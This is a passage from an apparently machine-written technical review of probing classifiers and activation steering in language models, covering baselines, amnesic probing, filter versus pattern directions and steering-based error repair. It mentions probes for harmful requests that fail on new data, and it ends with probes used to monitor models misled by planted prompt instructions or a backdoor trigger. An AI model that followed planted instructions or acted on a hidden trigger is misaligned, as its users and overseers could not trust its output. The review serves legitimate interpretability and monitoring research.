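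Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward only memorisation, whereas real labels depend on context. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, and subtracting it from accuracy on the real task can penalise a model for making words easy to recognise.

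Another approach measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This number is small if a simple probe can learn the labels from a few examples. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case from Voita and Titov's work in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on a control task with random labels. The real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, so the two tasks differed much more in bits than in accuracy.

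These methods help show that the information was in the vectors before anyone trained a probe, but none of them tests whether the model uses the property.

### Probes that read a correlated property

A selective probe may still be reading the wrong property. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a layer's activations might predict whether a model will refuse a request because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The probe would be accurate even if changing the layer's activations had no effect on the refusal.

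One sign of this problem is that a probe fails on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests from a model's activations. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a probe trained on one collection of malicious requests was 99.6% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind, but 29.5% and 34.2% accurate on two other collections. A probe trained on a different collection fell from 98.8% to 7.5% and 11.9%. These probes labelled most of the new malicious requests as harmless, so they had probably learned the style or vocabulary of their training examples. The model may still represent harmfulness in a direction that the probes missed.

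Researchers can build a control for a correlate they suspect, but it rules out only that correlate. Besides giving each place in the written reasoning a random label, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same place as a second control. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which places succeed most often, but nothing else about success. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where chance and a perfect score are 0.5 apart. The real probes must therefore have read something besides the place.

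### Information left over from training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property that its task doesn't require. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers took a large collection of such problems and trained some networks only on those in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this training data, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary problems, in which tense varied.

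A probe then classified sentences as past or present tense. In one type of network, it was 82.8% accurate after the past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after the ordinary training, where chance was 50%. The results were similar for three other types of network, and for classifying whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, a probe on the same type of network reached only about 61% to 64% accuracy. This was still above chance, and again nearly the same whether or not tense varied in the training data.

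The probe in these experiments was an MLP with 200 hidden units, so it could have learned some of the task itself. The researchers limited this risk by training and testing the probe on different words. Comparing the two kinds of training is also more informative than looking at the accuracies alone, because the probe had the same capacity in both cases.

In a more controlled test on an artificial task, researchers trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half the strings contained a "c" at a random later place, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers made the network's vectors smaller, the network solved its task as well as before, but the probe became less accurate. This suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it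 doesn't need, because training rewards correct answers and doesn't necessarily penalise extra information.

The residual stream of a transformer could accumulate by-products in the same way. But a modern language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so it is hard to name a property that would never help it. It therefore makes sense to call a property a by-product only with respect to a particular output.

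### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Researchers can test whether a model needs a property by removing it and measuring the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's vectors, then removed the directions that the probe used. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what remained, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered vectors.

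Removing any directions could harm the model, so they also removed the same number of random ones. The table shows five of the six properties they tested. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. This figure is high because the word was in BERT's input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
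|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine labels | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse labels | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing the directions that encode part of speech hurt BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, so BERT relied on this information. A probe could also easily decode where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt the predictions.

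The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with the property's importance. The rank correlation was close to zero, but six properties are too few to show that there is no relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence because a probe can decode them even though the model doesn't need them.

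Even this example depends on the output. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. For phrase ends, the drops were 1.5 and 0.4 points. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from context.

The method can also remove too much, because other properties may share the same directions. To check this, the researchers gave the labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the fine part-of-speech labels, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) shows that two newer methods remove a property with fewer unrelated changes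 than the repeated projections.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the limitations of probes known at the time. According to Truong, it covers missing baselines, overly complex probes, the choice of task and data, and the gap between correlation and causation, and it recommends interventions whenever a claim is about what the model uses. This is now the usual view, but it doesn't specify which direction to intervene on.

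### Why a probe's weights can point the wrong way

The obvious choice is the direction of the probe's weights, because the probe reads the property with them. An example with two dimensions shows why this can fail. Suppose that a vector contains a signal $x$, which the probe should read, and noise $n$, which it should ignore:

$$h = x\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1) = (x+n,\; n).$$

A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $x$ exactly. But when $x$ changes, the vector moves along (1,0), which is 45 degrees away from the weights. The second weight does not indicate where $x$ is, because it only cancels the noise.

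Let $x = 1$ and $n = 3$, so that $h = (4,3)$, and suppose a researcher wants to raise $x$ to 2. Adding (1,0) gives (5,3), which has the new $x$ and the old $n$. Adding half the probe's weights gives (4.5, 2.5). The probe returns 2 in both cases, but the second change also lowers $n$ to 2.5. Although $n$ is noise for this probe, it may encode something else, such as the topic of the text, in which case steering along the probe's weights also changes the topic.

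Steering along the probe's weights, (1, −1), can have no effect even on a layer that uses $x$. Suppose a later layer applies the weights (1, 1), so its output is $x + 2n$. If $x$ rises by 1 and $n$ stays the same, the output rises by 1. But adding any multiple of (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged, because the increase in $x$ and the decrease in $n$ cancel. A researcher who steered this way would wrongly conclude that the layer does not use $x$.

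#### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described this problem for recordings of brain activity. In one of their examples, which has the same form as the one above, one channel measures a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another measures only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. They warn that a surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

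In another of their examples, one channel contains the signal and correlates with the correct label at 0.83. A second channel contains no signal and correlates with the label at only 0.04. Combining the two with weights of 1 and 2, respectively, raises the correlation to 0.92, because the second channel cancels noise in the first.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a linear probe with one output, one can turn the filter $w$ into a pattern $a$ by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations:

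$$a \propto \Sigma_h w.$$

If $x$ and $n$ are independent and both have a variance of 1, this recovers the correct direction in the example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

When a property has two values, a simpler way to get the pattern is to subtract the mean activation for one value from the mean for the other. Bogdan and Lindsey's steering vectors were differences between means, so their test for conflicting neighbours avoids the problem of steering along a filter.

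A pattern shows how the activations differ when the property differs, including differences due to anything else that varies with the property in the chosen texts. It doesn't show whether later layers use those differences.

#### Which direction steers best

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared filters, patterns and the directions between them in three language models. They used two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within each class, their directions are

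$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects strongly for noise. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the means. Stronger steering always changes more of the output, so the researchers compared all directions at strengths that had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

The best direction for probing was not the best for steering in any of the six combinations of model and concept. Steering worked better closer to the difference between the means. Repeating the comparison at ten depths in each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 cases. The exact best direction for steering was less consistent. For reviews, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference between the means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and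 the steering used matched texts.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also recommends the pattern for specifying a concept. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, its results improved steadily as the direction moved from the filter towards the pattern.

### Probes that favour quiet directions

The fitting method can make a probe's weights even worse for steering. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a birth year. The simplest kind, ordinary least squares, minimises only the prediction error. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$.

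Suppose one describes the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated. For a component with variance $\sigma_v^2$ and covariance $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ with the target, a probe trained on $n$ examples has the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty, a component that hardly varies can get a very large weight. For example, a component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. A component with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second component. With 100 examples and a target variance of 1, sampling noise alone would typically produce a covariance of that size. With a penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the first component dominates.

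#### The two experiments

Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the model must keep track of how likely each state is. The researchers know the process exactly, so they can calculate what the model should output if they change these probabilities inside it. The unpenalised probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for the best ridge probe. But steering with the unpenalised probe had virtually no effect. The error between the model's output and the correct output was 0.21 after this steering, compared with 0.002 after steering with the ridge probe.

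The second experiment tested Llama-2-7B on the birth years of 8,000 people. The model completed sentences such as "[name] was born in 19". The researchers took the activation for one person, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction to produce this change.

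| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after replacement | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Replacing the least-squares component left the error at 13.7, the same as without any intervention. The ridge probe read the birth year less accurately, but replacing its component halved the error.

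Testing the probes on held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. It would not have exposed the problem in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe remained about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, even though the least-squares direction was still inert.

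The agreement between ridge and DAS is informative because the researchers fitted each ridge probe only to read the target, and used the interventions only to choose its penalty. But DAS can find pathways that a model doesn't normally use, so it is an imperfect standard.

#### What the inert direction means

Even given these results, the models may use some of the information that the least-squares probes read. In the small transformer, 91.5% of the probe's squared weight was on a single component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$. A component that varies so little can contribute only a little to the probe's predictions, even with a huge weight. The probe's accuracy must come mostly from components that have smaller weights but vary more, and the model may well use those. The experiment does show that the probe's weight vector is a bad direction for intervention.

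Ridge regression helps for a reason that connects these results to filters and patterns. As $\lambda$ grows, the formula makes each weight proportional to the component's covariance with the target. Multiplying the least-squares weights by the covariance matrix gives the same direction, so increasing the penalty moves a probe from the filter towards the pattern. In the two-dimensional example, with variances of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda$ per training example, the ridge direction is

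$$(1+\lambda,\; -1).$$

Without a penalty, it is 45 degrees from the true direction of $x$, compared with about 27 degrees at $\lambda = 1$ and about 6 degrees at $\lambda = 9$.

In Llama, however, too large a penalty made interventions worse again, which may be due to sampling noise. The largest component of the activations has a variance of about 25,600, so with 8,000 people, noise alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with the birth year. A component with a variance of 1 can't have a covariance above 1, even if it is perfectly correlated with the birth year. Large irrelevant components can therefore dominate the weights once these depend only on covariance.

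Emneby and colleagues propose fitting probes with a range of penalties and choosing the one whose direction works best under intervention. This doesn't guarantee that the model uses the chosen direction, and the best ridge probe in Llama still left about half of the original error. They also used the same data to choose the penalty and to report its success, although this probably matters little with only about a dozen candidates. The study covers one large model and probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes, including the ones for the slots, predict categories.

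### A model that counts objects

In the examples so far, the probe and the model may read different directions of the same vector. They can also differ in which positions they read, and when. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, as a language model processes a sequence of tokens. An extra token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image for the final classification. Huang and Chang trained the model to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles on an empty background, until it made no errors.

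In the patching experiments, the researchers took an image with two objects, A and B, and made a copy without B. Object A looks the same in both images. They then replaced the vector at A in the one-object image with the vector at A from the two-object image, one layer at a time. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse replacement changed it from 2 to 1. The vector at A must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image that affected the answer. Yet linear probes could read the total count from object tokens only poorly in these layers.

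The results were reversed in the final layers, where probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate but replacing the vector at A no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the token's vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively explain this by how information moves between tokens. In the middle layers, attention is still moving evidence from the object tokens to the CLS token. Replacing the CLS token there has little effect because attention then adds more evidence from the original image. In the final layers, attention no longer takes the count from the object tokens, so the accurate information in those tokens comes too late to affect the output.

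The finding that final-layer object tokens are inert is convincing because there is a clear reason why nothing reads them. The finding about the middle layers needs more caution. The probes had to tell ten counts apart, whereas the patching experiment only measured whether the model preferred 2 to 1. A vague signal that there is at least one other object could be enough to change that preference, even if a probe can't read an exact number from it. The larger examples support this, because when the source image had three objects and the target only one, patching the remaining object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

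The probes may also have had too little data. The dataset had 1,000 images, 750 of them for training, and the researchers sampled one object token from each image. A linear probe can easily overfit 750 vectors with 768 entries, so the probes' low accuracy may understate what the middle layers contain. The patching results held for 20 pairs of images but come from only one trained model.

### Features that a probe and a model share

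Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a language model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers when asked whether statements were true or false. A probe on layer 20 could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.

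They ranked these features in two ways. The first ranking measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights. The second used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would affect the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is more overlap than expected by chance, which would be less than one feature, but most of the features that aligned best with the probe were not among those that seemed to affect the answer most.

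Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the activations and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements not used for the rankings, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes were not due to general disruption of the model.

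The comparison somewhat favours the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the features with the largest gradients did no better than those closest to the probe. The table compares sets of 16 features, and its last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in the probe's output |
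|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The most effective set came from the probe alone. The researchers chose the 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output. A feature's contribution depends on both how active it is and how well it aligns with the probe's weights. Only 3 of these features were among the 16 closest to the weights. A feature that aligns well can still contribute little if it is rarely or only weakly active. The covariance matrix in the formula for patterns makes a similar correction by giving less importance to directions in which the activations hardly vary.

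Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so this probe read something that the model uses. The study is therefore more useful as a warning against inferring a model's mechanism from a probe's weights than as an example of information that the model ignores. Most of the changes were from "True" to "False", and the answers did not become more truthful. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

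## Wrong answers from models whose activations hold the right one

When a model answers correctly, a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the model may have taken the same information from somewhere else. Errors are easier to interpret, because if a probe can read the right answer from the activations when the model gives a wrong one, the information it read did not determine the output. Four studies from 2026 looked for such cases and then tried to correct the model by steering. In one, steering raised accuracy in all eight models. In the other three, it corrected a minority of errors or none.

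### Legible failures

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, call an error legible if a linear probe can recover the right answer from the model's activations. Their task is close to the one in the earlier capacity study. Each text pairs eight entities with eight tasks, all single words, so one line might be "baker: sweep". The list is followed by 64 random tokens, which make recall harder, and then the query "The task for baker is:". The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so neither a model nor a probe could guess the task from the entity.

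The model's answer is the task with the highest logit out of 25 possible tasks. The researchers compared the probe with a baseline of 12.5%, the accuracy of guessing at random among the eight tasks in the text.

The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, three times each. Every run had 600 trials in three groups of 200. They used one group to fit a probe at each layer, another to choose the layer, and the third to measure accuracy. Choosing the layer on the test trials would have inflated the result, because a model has dozens of layers and one of them may do well by luck.

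Two models made too few errors to measure. In the other 14, the probe's accuracy on trials the model got wrong was 0.196 above the baseline on average, with a 95% interval from 0.101 to 0.296. The probe was right on about a third of these trials. Its accuracy ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B and tended to be higher in models that did better on the task.

#### Changing the query

A probe could score above 12.5% on errors without reading any binding. For example, if a model mostly failed on the last pair in the list, a probe that always returned the last task would score well on the errors. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list the same and asked about all eight entities in turn. A probe that does not use the query returns the same task all eight times and is right once. The real probes averaged 0.371 above that one-in-eight level (interval 0.243 to 0.503)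 and exceeded it in 15 of the 16 models.

These averages appear to include queries that the models answered correctly, so they don't directly show that the probe follows the query on errors. For some models, though, this can be inferred from the model's accuracy and the probe's. Pythia-1.4B answered about 26% of ordinary trials correctly, and the probe followed the changed query 71% of the time. If the model was equally accurate on the changed queries, the probe must have been right on at least 61% of the model's errors, while a probe that ignored the query could have been right on at most 17%.

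The probe reads the last token of the query, where the model computes its answer. Attention may already have brought the right task to that token. The result therefore can't show whether a model could use a copy on another entity's tokens, such as one in the prior-entity slot.

#### What the logits may still contain

It is tempting to conclude that the right answer was in the activations and got lost before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a follow-up study, give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the model's logits for the two answers are

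$$S = (0,\; Z-2).$$

The second logit is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But that logit is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, so anyone who sees the logits can work out the right answer. The logits contain everything the probe reads, and the model is wrong because it picks the answer with the largest logit.

To test this on a real model, they trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's last vector and another on its logits. On 193 model errors, the first decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the second 18.1%, and the difference in their prediction error was close to zero. Each text had six pairs, so picking one of the listed tasks at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Neither decoder clearly read the binding, so the test can't settle whether the logits had lost it.

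### Repairing the errors

For the repair test, Ravulapalli and colleagues used texts with six pairs and 256 distractor tokens that resembled code. They averaged the activations at the query for each task, which gave a mean $\mu_c$ for task $c$. If the model's answer was $e$ and the probe's was $\hat c$, they changed the activation $h$ to

$$h + 0.5\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\rVert}$$

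and ran the remaining layers. The method doesn't need the correct answer, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model agree.

Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average (interval 0.066 to 0.280), but the gain varied widely. The table also shows two controls, one using a random direction of the same length and the other using the same formula with the correct task in place of the probe's.

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Errors repaired | Random direction | Correct task | Correct answers kept |
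|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% → 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% → 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% → 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% → 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% → 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% → 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% → 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% → 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

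The last column shows how often steering spoiled a correct answer, which can happen when the probe misreads a binding that the model got right. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering repaired about 84 errors in 400 test trials and spoiled about 46 correct answers. When the target is the correct task, steering can't change a correct answer, because the model's answer already matches the target.

The controls show that the gain depends on the direction of the push and not just on disturbing the model. But pushing an activation towards the mean for "sweep" should favour "sweep" whether or not the model normally uses that direction. The push is also large, at half the length of the activation. The test therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, and that steering towards the probe's answer often helps. The study doesn't compare steering with the simpler method of printing the probe's answer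 whenever it differs from the model's.

The output was no less sensitive to the binding direction on wrong trials, which rules out reduced sensitivity as an explanation for the errors but doesn't identify their cause. Putting the decoded pair back into the prompt also raised accuracy, by 0.205 on average in six models, although it lowered accuracy in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which already answered 94% of the queries correctly. Inserting a pair with a wrong task lowered accuracy in all 18 runs.

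#### A weaker result on other models

Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the experiments with new code on eight models, using four pairs and no distractors. On errors, the probes again beat the 25% baseline in all eight models, with accuracies of 47% to 80%. The repair replicated less well. In four Pythia models, it fixed 25% to 59% of errors, compared with 7% to 14% for random directions. In the other four models, which have 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, it fixed at most 19%. Even with the correct task as the target, it fixed only 13% to 38% in those models. The researchers blame the steering location, which they had set in advance and not tuned for each model.

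The probe also can't always read the right answer. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy on questions the model got wrong was close to the baseline when a later instruction in the text changed a pair, or when a pair held only within part of the text.

The follow-up study shows that the effect of steering depends heavily on the probe. At an early stage of Pythia-1.4B's training, steering towards the correct task repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's answer repaired 56. Across all test trials at that stage, steering towards the probe's answer lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. By the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

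### Three studies in which steering corrected little

#### Clinical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 400 patient cases, half invented by a physician and half taken from real messages. Doctors judged 144 of the cases hazardous. The model wrote a free-text reply to each case, and a program searched the replies for words that indicate urgency. By this measure, the model detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79.

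A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). This figure includes hazards the model detected, but the probe's AUROC on the hazards the model missed must be at least about 0.97, which is the value if the probe ranked all the detected ones perfectly.

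The researchers then steered along the difference between the mean activations for detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses and caused 5 new ones, while a random direction corrected 7 and caused 7. They didn't complete the random control at the highest strength. The counts cover only hazards, so they don't show whether steering increased false alarms.

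Other methods did no better. Setting 20 hazard-related features of a sparse autoencoder to the levels typical of detected hazards changed no outcome. In a different model with built-in medical concepts, the best intervention on hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but disrupted 25 of 47 correct detections. Intervening on random concepts worked about as well.

The gap of 53 percentage points that Basu and colleagues describe between knowledge and action is misleading, because they subtract a detection rate (45%) from an AUROC (98.2%), and the two measure different things. The gap also depends on the program that read the replies. With a better version of that program, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, or to about 105 hazards. About 40 of the 79 supposed misses may therefore have been adequate replies, with nothing for steering to correct.

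The probe's score may be inflated too. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so a probe that detected only who wrote a case would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

#### Medical question answering

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied multiple-choice medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can usually answer. Liu labelled the long wrong answers to a question "overthinking" if at least six of ten sampled answers were correct. These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

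A probe at the end of an answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model on 1,273 test questions, including steering along the probe's weights or differences between means, steering several layers at once, and steering in subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy, and steering along a direction common to all types of error lowered it by 12.1 percentage points.

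The steering did affect the model. In a rerun of three conditions, it changed 38% to 56% of the answers, and the same code changed how often the model refused requests. Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction is entangled with directions the model needs for the task. By one measure, 88% of it overlapped with the common error direction, while a direction for refusal had almost no such overlap. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had little effect on average. Liu acknowledges that the direction might instead be a necessary part of correct reasoning, which would explain the drop in accuracy equally well.

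A small trained network that edited the activations nonlinearly did somewhat better. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, a gain of 2.8 points.

#### Hallucination

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The models had 117 million to 7 billion parameters and answered between 10% and 64% of the questions correctly. The probes' best AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.73.

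The researchers steered at six strengths along the difference between right and wrong answers, just before the model began to answer. No wrong answer became correct in any model. They take this as evidence that the direction doesn't control hallucination, but acknowledge that they may have steered in the wrong place or at the wrong strength.

An exact zero is suspicious because Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong, and steering that changed many of its answers would probably have corrected at least one by luck. Roy and colleagues report no check that their steering changed the answers in a useful range, and no positive control like Liu's. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than its consistency suggests.

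### Why the results differ

The studies steered along directions with very different content:

| Study | What the probe predicts | What the steering direction separates |
|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Which task belongs to the entity | Two particular tasks, chosen for each trial |
| Basu and colleagues | Whether a case is hazardous | Detected and missed hazards |
| Liu | Whether an error is overthinking | In most versions, correct answers and types of error |
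| Roy and colleagues | Whether an answer will be wrong | Right and wrong answers |

The most important difference seems to be that the direction in the binding task specifies the new answer, while a direction from "wrong" to "right" does not specify whether the model should say "Paris" or "Lyon". A direction of the second kind can help only if it leads the model to retrieve or reason differently. Other work is consistent with this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction from a signal of correctness, and none consistently raised success on new questions, though its tests were small. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also found no dependable gain from steering in six code models whose activations contained information about correctness.

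Triage is a partial exception, because the answer is whether a case is hazardous. But the researchers steered along the difference between detected and missed hazards, which had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction from harmless to hazardous cases. Steering along the harmless-to-hazardous direction would have been closer to the successful repair test.

The tasks also differ in whether the right answer is available to the model. The binding texts always contain it, but a small model may never have learned the answer to a trivia question. A probe could then correctly predict an error, but no direction could supply the missing fact. Missing knowledge can't explain Liu's result, because the model usually answered those questions correctly.

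Timing is a better explanation there. Liu's probe was only 54.4% accurate at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, where chance was 50%. Most of the signal must therefore form during the answer, too late for steering that begins with the first token. The later probe's 71.6% isn't directly comparable because its baseline differs, but that probe was still more accurate, at 62.3%, when both classes were weighted equally. The binding task avoids this problem because its answer is a single token.

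Finally, steering at the chosen place may have little effect on the output. The correct-task control measures this. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, steering toward a correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so no probe could have helped much at that layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it repaired 94%, so the probe was the main limit. The other three studies have no equivalent control, so it is hard to tell whether they steered in the wrong direction or in the wrong place.

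Researchers could test these explanations on the binding task itself by steering along one fixed direction, from wrong trials to right ones, at the layers where the targeted method works. If this failed, what the direction encodes would be enough to explain much of the clash. If it worked, the tasks or the timing would be more likely causes.

### Propositional probes

The probes described so far each predict a single label. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist". Training a separate probe for every possible statement would be impractical, so they combined simple probes with the binding vectors from Feng and Steinhardt's earlier work.

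The texts describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. For each of these four domains, a linear probe runs on every token's activation $h$ at layer 20 of 40 in Tulu-2-13b. The probe's direction $u_i$ for each possible value is the mean activation for that value minus the average over all values in the domain. The probe returns the value with the largest dot product $u_i \cdot h$, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold.

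This gives a set of names and a set of traits, but not who has which. To pair them, Feng and colleagues used second derivatives to find a binding subspace, in which the vectors for a name and its trait are similar. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Find all tokens at which the name probe returns a name.
2. Find all tokens at which another probe returns a country, occupation or food.
3. Assign each of these values to the name whose vector is most similar in the binding subspace.

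The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. The probes scored within 10% of what the model scored when asked directly, on a measure of overlap between the recovered and true statements.

In the more interesting tests, instructions planted in the prompt, a backdoor (a hidden trigger learned in training) or gender bias made the model's answers contradict the text. In all three cases, the statements the probes extracted were more faithful to the text than the model's output. Dai and colleagues describe the same pattern for gender bias. Asking the model works well when the text fits a stereotype but much less well when the text contradicts it, while the binding subspace is more robust.

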